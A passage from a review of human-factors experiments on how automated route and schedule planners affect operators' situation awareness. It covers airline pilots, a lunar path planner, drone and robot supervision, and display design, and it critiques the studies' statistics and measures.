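On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots went north around the storms. Nine of the ten pilots with the on-request version of the program chose its northern route, as did nine of the ten with the automatic version. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storms. Four sketching pilots drew routes on both sides of the storms before deciding, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

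Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single choice. Pilots who sketched had to choose their route point by point, and at one point the more direct leg ran close to the storm. They zoomed in to compare the legs, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable, but only the close look at one leg made pilots think about a risk to the whole plan.

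Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass north of a storm with a tailwind or south of it with a headwind. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 19 went north.

The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was designed to make the program recommend a poor route. The program treated the forecast as certain, so its default route went east, between two severe storms that could have merged. A better route was available to the west if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

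| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Drew routes of more than one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Marquez and Cummings suggest that pilots in this experiment chose poor routes because they explored less when the computer offered a solution. That fits the Chicago flight, but on the San Antonio flight the pilots with automatic suggestions explored the most. They erred when comparing the routes. Several drew the western route, rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end, and went back to the eastern route without examining it as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

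A sketching pilot, who had the least automation of anyone in the experiment, arrived at the same poor route without any suggestion. From Pueblo he chose Amarillo as his next point because it was further from a storm than the alternative, and from Amarillo he chose Wichita Falls. He could defend each leg, but he never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one, and in the debriefing he too said that the western route was clearly better. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a pilot handling the parts of a route competently but missing how they combined.

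Layton and colleagues end by stressing that a system's design could induce 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan, but this overstates the effect because 10% chose the same plan without that design. The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance (an exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.30). The evidence that automatic suggestions change how people plan is stronger than the evidence that they lead to worse plans.

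The last case shows why a choice of route is a poor substitute for a test of awareness. An isolated storm stood near Dallas, and the version of the program made no clear difference to the route pilots chose. Ten of the 30 pilots flew south of the storm because it was moving north-east, though this used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Most of the others took the shorter northern route. Two pilots who knew the same facts could have disagreed about whether the extra distance was worth it.

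Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation because it leaves unclear which feature of the design misled people, or when. They also reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved, since the pilot who went through Amarillo was as involved as he could be.

### Planning against the clock

Marquez and Cummings review two later experiments that put people under more time pressure. In Chen and Pritchett (2001), pilots had to plan a new path in an emergency and land as soon as possible without violating limits on weather, airspace or the aircraft. They used charts alone, a computer aid, or an aid with a plan already loaded. Pilots did worst using the aid without a loaded plan and best when they adopted the loaded plan, though not significantly better than with charts.

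Chen and Pritchett still favoured the loaded plan, because a few pilots could not produce a satisfactory path themselves. However, some pilots left the loaded plan unchanged when they could have improved it, and some accepted false information from the aid.

Johnson and colleagues (2002) gave participants between 20 and 125 seconds to re-plan a route so that it avoided threats and reached its targets on time with enough fuel. Some participants had no help, while others started from a route that met the time and fuel limits, one that avoided the hazards, or one that did both but was not the best available. The route that did both was most useful when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time, the differences mostly shrank, except at around one minute, when people with more automation did worse. People also changed the route less often when the software had done the most planning.

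People may have made fewer changes because they didn't understand the route well enough to improve it, or because they understood it and thought it was good enough. Either way, the pattern is awkward for a supervisor, because people benefit most from a planner when they have the least time to check its work.

### The Moon planner experiment

Marquez and Cummings (2008) measured awareness as well as performance. Their 27 participants, mostly graduate students, planned four walks across real lunar terrain, with five minutes for each. For two walks, they placed every waypoint, and the software only calculated the path's cost. For the other two, they placed one waypoint in a designated area, and the software drew the segments on either side of it. They could adjust the path by hand in both conditions.

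The cost depended on the light, which is hard to judge on the Moon because the ground is all one colour. Participants used two cost functions:

> Elevation Score = cos(2φ) + 2
>
> Sun Score = (cos(2θ) + 2) × (cos(2φ) + 2)

In the Sun Score, φ is the sun's height above the horizon minus the slope of the ground, and θ is the angle between the sun's direction and the walker's. Lower scores are better. When the sun is at 45° and the ground is flat, the second bracket equals 2. Walking at right angles to the sun then scores 1 × 2 = 2, walking diagonally towards it scores 4, and walking straight at it scores 6.

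The Sun Score is the harder function to minimise, both because it has an extra variable and because it couples neighbouring segments of the path. Moving one waypoint changes the walker's direction on both sides of it, so a change that improves one segment can worsen the next. Few people have everyday experience of this kind of coupling.

| | Set every waypoint | Set one waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Path-cost error, Elevation Score | 4.88% | 0.24% |
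| Path-cost error, Sun Score | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Average time per walk | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Awareness questions right, out of 4 | 3.19 | 2.33 |
| Participants with at least 3 right | 22 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

The software almost eliminated errors and saved about 80 seconds per walk, but people knew less afterwards. The differences in average error, time and awareness were all statistically significant (p of 0.001 or less).

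The gain in path cost is less surprising given how error was measured. Error is the extra cost of a path compared with the lowest-cost path the software could find. The same software drew the segments, using the same cost function, so a participant who put the waypoint in a sensible place was almost certain to score well. The error doesn't measure how good the paths would be if the cost function left out something important, such as loose ground.

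Marquez and Cummings attribute the fall in awareness to a loss of sensitivity analysis, which they measured by the share of time participants spent adjusting their paths. When participants set every waypoint, they spent 42% of their time adjusting the path under the Elevation Score and 50% under the Sun Score. When the software drew the segments, they adjusted much less, and most just placed a new waypoint and let the software draw another path.

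People using automated planning still explored alternatives. In her thesis, Márquez describes them trying waypoint after waypoint in the designated area and watching the total cost change, which she calls "whole-path" sensitivity analysis. This probably taught them less about why a path was low-cost than adjusting single segments would have. Someone who turns one segment towards the sun and sees its cost rise learns how the sun affects cost, whereas comparing two finished paths shows only which has the lower cost, because the software has already accounted for the sun in both. The earlier account of untried alternatives therefore needs a small correction, since people may try many and still miss the informative ones.

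### Does the explanation hold up?

Marquez and Cummings conclude that awareness depended on both time spent on the task and sensitivity analysis. The experiment can't separate the two, because people who let the software draw the segments also spent a third less time on the task. They might have scored just as badly after 162 seconds of planning by hand. To separate the causes, an experiment would have to keep the time constant, or give everyone the same automation and make only half of them adjust their paths.

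Even when participants set every waypoint, some spent most of their time adjusting one or two paths, while others kept making new ones. Comparing these groups would partly test whether adjusting a path builds awareness. If it does, the first group should have answered more questions correctly. Márquez found no significant difference in the groups' path costs (p = 0.70 for the Elevation Score and 0.68 for the Sun Score), but did not report a comparison of their awareness scores.

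The questions are a more serious problem. As the section on scoring explained, participants always planned by hand first and answered different questions in each condition, so the later questions might just have been harder. The published scores are compatible with a surprisingly simple version of this:

| Questions right | Set every waypoint | Set one waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 people | 1 person |
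| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 |

Participants gave 86 correct answers out of 108 when they set every waypoint, and 63 out of 108 when they set one. A single hard question could account for nearly all of this drop. If one of the four later questions was so hard that only one person got it right, the other 62 correct answers would come from the remaining 81 attempts, a rate of 77%, compared with 80% when participants set every waypoint. A smaller drop on every question could produce similar totals, and scores for each question would show which happened. Practice and tiredness could also have affected the later scores.

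It is also unclear what kind of knowledge people lost, because Marquez and Cummings combined the scores for perception and comprehension questions. The perception questions asked about things on the screen, such as the sun's position, which is a local fact. The comprehension questions asked about the cost function, for example how the cost of a path would change if the sun moved. They come closer to testing global awareness, because cost is a property of the whole path. There were 54 answers of each kind in each condition, and 23 fewer correct answers in total with the automated segments. If all 23 were answers to comprehension questions, comprehension fell by 43 percentage points while perception held steady, which would look like narrowing. But the drop could also have come entirely from the perception questions, which would mean only that people kept less track of things on the screen.

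It would have been reasonable for participants not to look at the sun, because the software already took it into account. This would be dangerous only if the software had the wrong position for the sun, which did not happen in this experiment. The claim by Marquez and Cummings that participants showed automation bias is weak for the same reason. They base it on participants not seeking more information than they needed, but the planner's segments really were the best, so accepting them was the right decision. The flight to San Antonio was a better test of bias because the advice there was poor.

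The experiment gives reasonable grounds to suspect that people learn less about a path when software draws most of it, but it doesn't prove that they lose global situation awareness in particular.

### When the planner's figures are wrong

*Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support* (Cummings, Marquez and Roy, 2012) reported a follow-up experiment in which the planner could be wrong. The 34 participants were again mostly graduate students. They all set their own waypoints and answered no awareness questions, so the experiment did not test whether the earlier fall in awareness would replicate. It examined sensitivity analysis closely.

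Participants minimised four costs of increasing mathematical complexity: distance, walking time (which depends on the slope), energy, and an "exploration" cost that combined energy with the sun's position. They then repeated the time and exploration tasks with inaccurate costs from the planner. The researchers told them about the inaccuracy, showed them examples of how large the errors might be, and rotated the maps so that they wouldn't recognise the tasks.

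| | Walking time | Exploration cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with accurate figures | 26% | 6.5% |
| Average error with inaccurate figures | 22% | 10.5% |
| People whose final path was worse than their first, with inaccurate figures | 6 of 34 | 12 of 34 |
| How much worse, on average | 17% | 3% |

The researchers had expected the more complex cost to be harder to work with, but walking time caused more trouble, they think because it was so sensitive to small changes in the path. In one of their examples, a small change to a path altered its walking time by 26%, whereas a larger change to the same path altered its exploration cost by only 2.6%. Under time pressure, people seem to have reacted to the large changes on the cost graph. A simple cost that changes sharply can therefore be harder to work with than a complex one that changes smoothly.

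The final paths matter more to an assessor. When the figures were accurate, only 2% of final paths were worse than the person's first attempt. When they were inaccurate, 18% of people made their path worse under the time cost and 35% under the exploration cost. By exploring alternatives, people learn what the tool's figures imply, whether or not the figures are right. In the drone example, a dispatcher could try a dozen arrival times for drone B in a tool that ignores the charging pad, and become more convinced that the timing doesn't affect drone D.

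About three quarters of the participants adjusted individual waypoints, which Cummings and colleagues call "local sensitivity analysis", and the rest drew whole new paths, which they call "global path regeneration". These labels describe how people edited a path and don't indicate what they knew about it. The two groups made similar errors, even with the inaccurate figures, but Márquez reports in her thesis that more adjusting was associated with smaller errors. This is indirect evidence at best for the 2008 explanation, because someone can find a better path by trial and error without being able to say why it is better.

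Cummings and colleagues also cite a series of studies of interactive optimisation, in which people could change vehicle routes that software had generated. They say this gave operators a better understanding of the solutions. This is closer to the kind of evidence needed to support the explanation, and it suggests that people can regain some of the understanding they lose when software plans for them, without planning everything by hand.

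### How far drivers and walkers can stand in for operators

Satellite navigation, the automated route planner most people know best, raises the same worry. Psychologists who study how people find their way distinguish *route knowledge*, the sequence of turns and landmarks along a path, from *survey knowledge*, a map-like understanding of where places lie in relation to one another. Someone with only route knowledge can walk back to the station along the streets they came by. If one of those streets is closed, they need survey knowledge to work out another way.

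Researchers can test route knowledge and survey knowledge separately. To test route knowledge, they can show a person a photograph of a junction and ask which way the route went. To test survey knowledge, they can ask the person to point towards a place that is out of sight, or to sketch a map. The Moon experiment could have asked people which way the path turned at a certain crater and in which direction the goal lay from the waypoint. That would have shown whether people who let the software draw the path lost track of the path's details, the layout of the terrain, or both.

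Survey knowledge, like global awareness, helps a person cope when the planned route fails, but the two differ. A courier might know every street in a city and still not realise that two deliveries need the same goods lift at noon. The courier can also learn the streets over several months because they stay the same, whereas the couplings between deliveries that a dispatcher has to track depend on the day's schedule and may be gone by evening.

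A driver's goal is usually simpler than a dispatcher's. Cummings and colleagues point to research on the travelling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. People are good at seeing short distances on a map, but they don't have the same intuition for other goals. A driver who wants the shortest way home can notice that a suggested route looks too long, but a dispatcher can't tell from a glance at the map whether a schedule makes good use of a charging pad.

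Drivers also have less reason to learn the layout. If the device works, they arrive whether or not they know where they are, and nobody expects them to take over planning for a fleet. Operators have training and some responsibility for catching mistakes, which may protect them, but this didn't fully protect the airline pilots on the way to San Antonio, who had thousands of hours of experience and still accepted a route between two severe storms.

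Evidence from drivers and walkers is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If people who follow instructions learn the turns but not the layout, an assessor has a reason to check whether dispatchers who follow a planner learn the times but not the clashes. The size of any loss has to be measured in people who do the job. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same flight re-routing experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who are a closer match than drivers or students. However, they planned around a storm for a single aircraft, whereas most dispatchers have to think about several at once.

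## What experiments with automated schedules and vehicle teams found

A person who supervises several vehicles has to keep track of how their schedules affect one another. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-2000s, software that pointed out clashes later in the schedule seemed to make operators neglect vehicles that needed immediate attention. The more common worry about automated planners is the opposite, that operators will lose track of how the schedules interact.

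### Asking for too many delays

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) used the four-drone simulation described earlier. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment more fully. Twelve people took part, nine of them air force officers or officer cadets. In each 30-minute session the drones had 19 targets to hit, each within its own short time window. Overlapping windows on different drones counted as a clash.

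Three people used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the operator had |
|---|---|
| Table | Arrival times and deadlines as text |
| Timeline | The same information as coloured bars, one row per drone |
| Recommendations | The timeline, with clashes highlighted and a suggestion of which target to delay |
| Automatic firing | The timeline, with software that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it |

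Everyone did a quiet session, in which the plan changed seven times, and a busy one, in which it changed 13 times. In the busy session, the group with recommendations had the lowest scores, although earlier studies had suggested that people do well when software recommends an action and leaves the decision to them. According to Cummings and Brzezinski, this group asked for more than twice as many delays as people without automated support.

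Operators could ask headquarters to delay a target, either because a drone was going to be late or to spread out their own work. The simulation granted each request with a probability that depended on *t*, the number of seconds left before the deadline:

> P(approval) = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

This gives a request for a delay about an 86% chance of success 15 minutes before the deadline, 49% five minutes before and 12% one minute before. Operators did not know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed. Many kept asking until the last moment anyway, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities. Persistence was more reasonable than the odds for a single late request suggest. If the simulation decided each request independently, five requests at five-second intervals, starting a minute before the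 deadline, would have had about a 43% chance of producing a delay. However, repeating requests took attention that other drones needed.

Mitchell and colleagues think that the highlighted clashes led operators to try to perfect the whole future schedule, which was too hard to do while running the current one. People with the plain table asked for delays only when they were about to miss a target, and did better than the researchers had expected. People with recommendations mostly watched the timeline, rarely looked at the map, and sometimes flew drones straight through areas where enemies could hit them. But people with the ordinary timeline did this too, so the recommendations can't be the only cause.

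Operators were also probably not thinking about the whole schedule. Mitchell and colleagues say that most requests served immediate needs, and that operators rarely considered how a delay would affect later targets. The software's suggestions had the same limitation. Each one removed a clash but sometimes created another, and the rest of the timeline stayed muted until every clash was gone. An operator who just followed the suggestions could therefore have gone from one clash to the next, paying attention to the couplings between schedules without understanding how they fitted together.

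The statistical evidence is also weaker than later summaries imply. In the busy session, the group with recommendations scored significantly lower than the group with automatic firing (p = 0.032), but not significantly lower than the groups with the table or the timeline. It made more delay requests, but the difference from the other groups combined was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). With three people in each group, one person who kept requesting delays could account for much of that difference.

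### The questions the researchers dropped

The experiment came close to measuring global awareness directly. During each session, operators received 12 questions by text message, six about the current situation and six about the future. For one question, they had to identify which of drone 1's targets drone 4 could most easily take over if drone 1 had to return to base. This question is global because answering it requires combining two schedules. For another, they had to identify which drones would reach their next navigation point by a certain time, which requires only a list of local facts.

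The answers did not agree with ratings that the researchers based on operators' behaviour, so the researchers kept only the ratings. They had some reason to distrust the answers, because replying to messages was the operators' lowest priority and an unanswered question scored zero, so a busy operator would have looked ignorant. But the ratings had problems too. They were based on how often drones took repeated hits in threat areas, how long they waited at targets, how many targets they missed, and how many changes of plan the operator handled correctly. The researchers had to judge which waits and missed targets were due to poor awareness, which is the same circular reasoning that can undermine accident investigations.

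The same problem affects the experiment's most striking result, a correlation of −0.89 between performance and the time drones spent waiting because of the operator's poor awareness. Such waiting made up 63% of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that awareness will always limit how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. But a missed target added 30 seconds of waiting time and lost the operator the points for hitting it, so waiting time and performance would be related whatever the operator knew.

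One operator's session shows how hard it is to infer awareness from behaviour. After a new target appeared, he tried several wrong routes for one drone and then left it circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets. Meanwhile, he flew two of the others almost exactly as planned. He may have lost track of the drone, or he may have understood the overall situation well enough to sacrifice it. Another overloaded operator tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with each until he gave up on one drone's targets.

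The group with automatic firing had the best overall scores, but they sometimes let the software destroy targets that new orders had removed from the plan. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as evidence of automation bias. But all 12 people together made only eight such errors, and the number did not differ significantly between versions. The people with the plain table, who had to fire every weapon themselves, made the most errors of this kind.

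### Showing the effects of a delay

In *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, Brzezinski and Cummings (2006) redesigned the software so that operators could see what a delay might do before they asked for it. They replaced the strong highlighting with dashed outlines and added a bar that rated the chance of approval as low, medium or high. They also replaced the recommendations with a what-if display called StarVis.

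StarVis shows a grey rectangle for each drone, with triangles that grow out of it when the schedule has problems. Triangles on the left represent targets the drone will reach late, and those on the right represent targets that clash with another drone's. A taller triangle means more targets, and each triangle's position at the top, side or bottom shows whether its targets have high, medium or low priority. If the operator ticks a target, yellow triangles show the problems that might result from delaying it.

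Cummings and Brzezinski compared three displays. One group had only the timeline. Another also had a version of StarVis that projected how a delay would affect the delayed drone, and the last group had a version that projected the effects on all four drones. The 15 participants, five per group, were students and young professionals with an average age of 24. After up to two hours of training, everyone did a quiet session and a busy one, again with seven and 13 changes of plan.

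The researchers had not predicted a winner. They thought that one-drone projections might lead people to overlook effects on the rest of the mission, but that all-drone projections might tempt them to spend too long on each decision. The results were surprisingly one-sided:

| Comparison | Performance | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| One-drone projections against timeline alone | Better (p = 0.009) | Better (p = 0.004) |
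| One-drone against all-drone projections | Better (p = 0.004) | Better (p = 0.013) |
| All-drone projections against timeline alone | No clear difference (p = 0.903) | No clear difference (p = 0.775) |

The three groups had fairly similar awareness scores in the quiet session. In the busy session, scores fell sharply for people with the timeline alone or all-drone projections, but not significantly for people with one-drone projections. People rated their workload lower with one-drone than with all-drone projections, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052). The displays made no significant difference to how quickly people answered messages.

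Cummings and Brzezinski attribute the result to the amount of information people had to combine. People had to consider up to four changing shapes with all-drone projections, but only one with one-drone projections. The single shape left out effects on the other drones, but people could use it to make a quick decision that was usually good enough. They therefore suggest that tools for urgent work should perhaps show local effects instead of global ones.

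### Was the all-drone display really worse?

The experiment is weaker evidence about awareness than it appears from the table, because the awareness and performance scores partly counted the same events. The researchers inferred awareness from missed targets, unnecessary circling, flights into threat areas and the share of plan changes handled correctly. The performance score also depended on which targets the operator destroyed and how much damage the drones took in threat areas. An operator who missed several targets would do badly on both scores, so the two columns mostly reflect the same result.

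The researchers did not ask the operators what they knew. An operator whose projections each covered one drone could have scored well by dealing promptly with each drone, without knowing how a delay to one would affect the others. The researchers could have tested this knowledge by stopping the simulation and asking which other drone would have a new clash if a certain target were moved back by a minute.

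Besides their scope, the displays differed in how easily operators could compare options. With one-drone projections, an operator could tick a target for each of two drones and compare the results side by side. All-drone projections showed only the combined effect of both ticks, so the operator had to tick one target, remember the result, untick it and tick the other. Only people with all-drone projections kept switching a tick on and off, which Cummings and Brzezinski note took time and mental effort. Operators might have done much better with a display that showed the effects on all four drones but also allowed comparisons.

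The group with one-drone projections also had global information. Both versions of StarVis showed current clashes between drones in the same way, and differed only in what they showed when the operator asked what a delay would do. The experiment therefore can't show that operators do better without a view of the whole plan.

The all-drone version did help with clashes, the experiment's closest test of global awareness. People with the timeline alone ran into significantly more clashes than people with either version of StarVis (p < 0.001), probably because they couldn't easily see the later effects of a delay. The two versions did not differ. The group with one-drone projections seems to have gained its advantage by concentrating on late arrivals, which can be foreseen mostly with local knowledge, instead of clashes. A late arrival would certainly mean losing a target, while a clash might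 only make the operator busy.

In a follow-up experiment, the one-drone version of StarVis again produced better results than a simpler bar chart that showed only late arrivals. This also suggests that information about clashes is useful, but the two displays looked different, so the extra information may not have been the only reason for the better results.

The results do not establish whether the redesign stopped people from asking for too many delays. Cummings and Brzezinski list fewer requests among the advantages of one-drone projections, but the number of requests did not differ significantly between the displays. People who asked for more delays had lower performance scores (r = −0.58), but excessive requests lost points, which would produce some correlation anyway. All three groups also had the bar showing the chance of approval, so the experiment can't show the bar's effect.

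The findings are still a good reason for designers to test an all-vehicle display before assuming it will help, but they are much weaker evidence that operators should see only one vehicle at a time.

### Robot teams with few couplings

The experiments that Lewis and Sycara reviewed had larger samples and a different task. Operators directed simulated robots through a damaged building, looked for victims through the robots' cameras, and marked each victim on a map. To mark a victim accurately, an operator had to know where the robot was, which way it and its camera were pointing, and where the victim was relative to landmarks, so Lewis and Sycara used marking accuracy as a sign of awareness.

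In one experiment, 15 people chose the robots' paths and looked for victims, while another 15 only looked for victims. Both groups worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots in turn. The people who only searched marked victims much more accurately (p < 0.0001). Their robots followed paths that an earlier participant had chosen, so no automated planner was involved. The result shows that people do a task better when someone else has taken over half of it.

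A further experiment did use an automated path planner. Sixty pairs of operators controlled 24 robots, and half of the pairs let the software plan the paths. These pairs found more victims and again marked them more accurately, although their robots covered about the same area. The timing data were mixed:

- Pairs with the path planner took less time to mark a victim after it appeared on camera (p = 0.034).
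- Pairs who planned the paths themselves took less time to mark a victim after selecting the robot (p = 0.009).

Lewis and Sycara suggest that automation changed what people attended to. People who planned paths had to study the map, so they already knew where a robot was when they selected it. People with the planner could spend more time watching the camera pictures and noticed victims sooner. On this reading, each group knew more about the part of the job it was doing. Lewis and Sycara also mention a simpler explanation, that people with the planner were more accurate because they had more time to place each mark carefully.

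Operators marked victims' positions less accurately when software took over collecting the pictures. Robots took panoramic photographs at chosen points, and operators searched these when they had time instead of watching live video. With four robots, people using live video found more victims when a mark had to be within 1.5 metres (p = 0.01) or 2 metres (p = 0.006) of the victim to count. In a later experiment with up to 12 robots, marking was also less accurate with panoramas. This might reflect poorer awareness, but people with live video could also drive a robot closer to a victim, which would make the victim's position easier to judge.

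These experiments show that automating one part of a job can help while automating another part does harm. They can't show what happens to global awareness, because each robot searched more or less independently, and the operator had little to know about how the robots' plans fitted together beyond avoiding overlaps and gaps. Lewis and Sycara expect individual autonomy to be less helpful when robots have to cooperate closely.

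*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes an experiment by Stubbs and colleagues that comes closer to testing knowledge of a whole team. Some operators had a robot "proxy" that helped them plan and supervised less autonomous robots on their behalf. They performed better than operators without a proxy and understood the robot team's capabilities more accurately. This suggests that people can delegate supervision and still understand the team. However, they could understand its capabilities without knowing whether its current tasks will interfere with one another.

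### Choosing from a list or accepting a proposal

In Roth and Schulte (2022), *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, ten military pilots flew simulated helicopter transport missions with three reconnaissance drones. Units on the ground asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit each request into the crew's own plan. The requests and the plan were coupled, because lending a drone could delay the crew's other tasks.

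The pilots handled the requests without help in two missions. In another two, the software listed workable solutions without ranking them. In the remaining two, it proposed the solution it rated best, which the pilot could accept or change. The simulation froze once in each mission, without warning. The pilot then marked each drone's position on an empty map and drew an area around it to show how uncertain he was.

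| Average compared with no help | List of solutions | Single proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the marked positions | 3% smaller | 25% larger |
| Area of uncertainty | 21% smaller | 30% larger |
| Time taken to handle a request | 29% shorter | 34% shorter |
| Workload rating | 12% higher | 12% lower |

The pattern fits the idea that people learn from comparing alternatives. Pilots often flicked through the list, and the map redrew the plan each time. Time on the task might explain the results of the Moon planner experiment, but it is unlikely to explain these, because pilots took only slightly longer with the list than with the single proposal, yet marked the drones' positions more accurately.

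The difference may not be real, however. Roth and Schulte describe the position errors as "significantly lower" without the single proposal, but they also state that their results are not significant, so they probably aren't using the word in its statistical sense. The proposals might also have moved more tasks between drones than the pilots' own choices did, which would make the positions harder to remember.

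The freeze test was a more direct measure of awareness than missed targets, but it covered only positions, which are local facts. The experiment was otherwise well suited to testing global awareness. After a pilot accepted a request, the researchers could have asked him which of the crew's own tasks it would delay. The software displayed these delays while he was considering a solution, so his answer would have shown whether he had noticed them.

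The pilots drew larger areas of uncertainty when their marks were less accurate, and some said they felt less aware. This is encouraging because an operator who knows he has lost track can look up the positions.

### A robot that chooses the next room

*Plan or not* (2014) compared a robot that could plan an entire search with one that could not. Nineteen volunteers recruited on a university campus each worked with one simulated robot for 20 minutes. They tried to report the number of casualties in as many of a building's 16 rooms as possible while also solving visual puzzles. After one minute they learned that some doors might be blocked, information the robot did not have.

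Both robots listed the actions they could take next. The planning robot also highlighted the one it preferred and took it if the person did not respond within ten seconds, while the other robot waited for a response. People with the planning robot reported more rooms, spent less time directing it and did better on the puzzles. Over much of the session they increasingly left the choices to the robot, then intervened more often as time ran out.

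The researchers had expected awareness to fall, but found no significant difference. They suggest that seeing the next action highlighted kept people informed. The evidence for this is weak, because they measured awareness with three items about the robot's position and actions in a questionnaire at the end. People may have felt well informed because the robot was doing well. The published statistics are also inconsistent, since the F value of 3.50 corresponds to a p value of about 0.08, not the reported 0.67. With a p value of 0.08 and only 19 people, a substantial effect on awareness would still be possible.

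The blocked doors would have been a better test, because the robot's route depended on them and only the person knew about them. Counting how often people steered the robot away from a blocked door before it wasted time there would have shown whether they still connected what they knew to where the robot was going.

### How the experiments compare

None of these researchers scored local and global knowledge separately, so the last column can only show how each result bears on narrowing, general loss or relief.

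| Study | What the software did | How the researchers measured awareness | Bearing on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Highlighted clashes and recommended delays, or fired automatically | Ratings of behaviour, after dropping the answers to questions | Fits none of the three; attention to future clashes may have displaced current tasks |
| Cummings and Brzezinski | Projected the effects of a delay on one drone or all four | Missed targets, circling, flights into threat areas, handling of plan changes | Unclear; one-drone projections helped, but mostly with late arrivals |
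| Lewis and Sycara, path planning | Planned the robots' paths | Accuracy and speed of marking victims | Freed attention, as relief predicts, but tested only local knowledge |
| Lewis and Sycara, panoramas | Collected pictures for later viewing | Accuracy of marking victims | Possible loss of local awareness |
| Stubbs and colleagues, in Chen and colleagues | Helped with planning and supervised other robots | Accuracy of beliefs about the team's capabilities | Leans towards relief, but did not test couplings |
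| Roth and Schulte | Listed or proposed ways to lend out a drone | Freeze probe on the drones' positions | A single proposal may reduce local awareness, which fits general loss better than narrowing |
| *Plan or not* | Planned one robot's search | Three questionnaire items | No clear support for any of the three |

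## Designing planning tools that keep the overall plan in view

A dispatcher loses track of the charging pad when neither the screen nor the work draws attention to it. Designers can therefore change what the screen shows or which parts of the job people do. Most of the evidence on both approaches again comes from studies that simulated unmanned vehicles and didn't score local and global awareness separately, so it supports some designs over others but doesn't prove that any of them protects global awareness.

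### A permanent overview

One remedy is an overview that stays on the screen and shows both the goals of the plan and the couplings between its parts. Suppose it is 14:00 and the planner has planned each drone's route separately, so B and D will clash at the pad and D will deliver two minutes late. Each of these displays covers the whole fleet, but most of them hide the clash:

| Display | What the dispatcher sees | Does it reveal the clash? |
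|---|---|---|
| Map | Two routes that pass through the pad | No, because it leaves out the times |
| List of deliveries | Four green ticks | No |
| One page per drone | B due at the pad at 14:20, D at 14:28 | Only to someone who compares the pages |
| Overall score | Three of four deliveries on time | Shows a problem but not its cause |
| Timeline for the pad | Two bars that overlap from 14:28 to 14:35 | Yes |
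| Pad timeline linked to deadlines | The same overlap, and D's delivery slipping to 15:12 | Yes, and shows why it matters |

The timelines in the earlier drone experiments had one row per drone. The last two displays here instead have a row for the shared resource, because the sub-plans interact through it.

If a better planner makes B wait until D has charged, their bars on the pad timeline no longer overlap, and B and D appear unrelated. A display that shows only unresolved conflicts is least informative when the planner is working well, so the timeline should also show B's wait and the reason for it.

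Operators need more than an overview of how well a plan meets its goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues used a screen that compared three plans for four vehicles: the current one, the planner's proposal, and the operator's modified version. Each plan appeared as a shape that filled with colour according to how much area the vehicles would search and what share of the high, medium and low priority tasks they would do. An operator could pick the fuller shape at a glance. But the shapes did not show why a task was missing from a plan, and one participant complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed to be idle. Everyone in the experiment had this screen, so the results don't show whether it helped.

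Overviews can also do harm. The four-drone version of StarVis suggests that busy people may struggle to combine several changing shapes. An overview that takes its data from the planner will also repeat the planner's omissions. If the planner leaves out the pad, the overview probably will too, and a dispatcher may trust the plan more because they have seen it "as a whole". The overview is failing if dispatchers can say how many deliveries will be late but not which drones are in each other's way, or if they study it while a single drone gets into trouble.

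### Letting operators set the goals

A planner uses an objective function to choose between plans. This is a formula that scores each plan on quantities such as area searched or fuel used. Designers usually fix the weight of each quantity in advance. Clare and colleagues let operators change the weights during the mission, partly because they hoped this would make the planner easier to understand.

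Thirty students and researchers supervised three vehicles that searched for and tracked targets, and a fourth that carried weapons. Each person did two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. Ten people had a planner with fixed weights. Another ten could give priority to one of five goals at a time: covering area, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. The last ten could choose any combination of these goals. A chosen goal had a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless the operator chose it.

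The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, but they differed in awareness. Clare and colleagues measured awareness by how accurately people answered questions sent by text message and how often they correctly relabelled unidentified targets after receiving new intelligence. People who could combine goals relabelled targets more accurately than people with fixed weights (p = 0.003). They also answered the questions most accurately, although the overall difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046).

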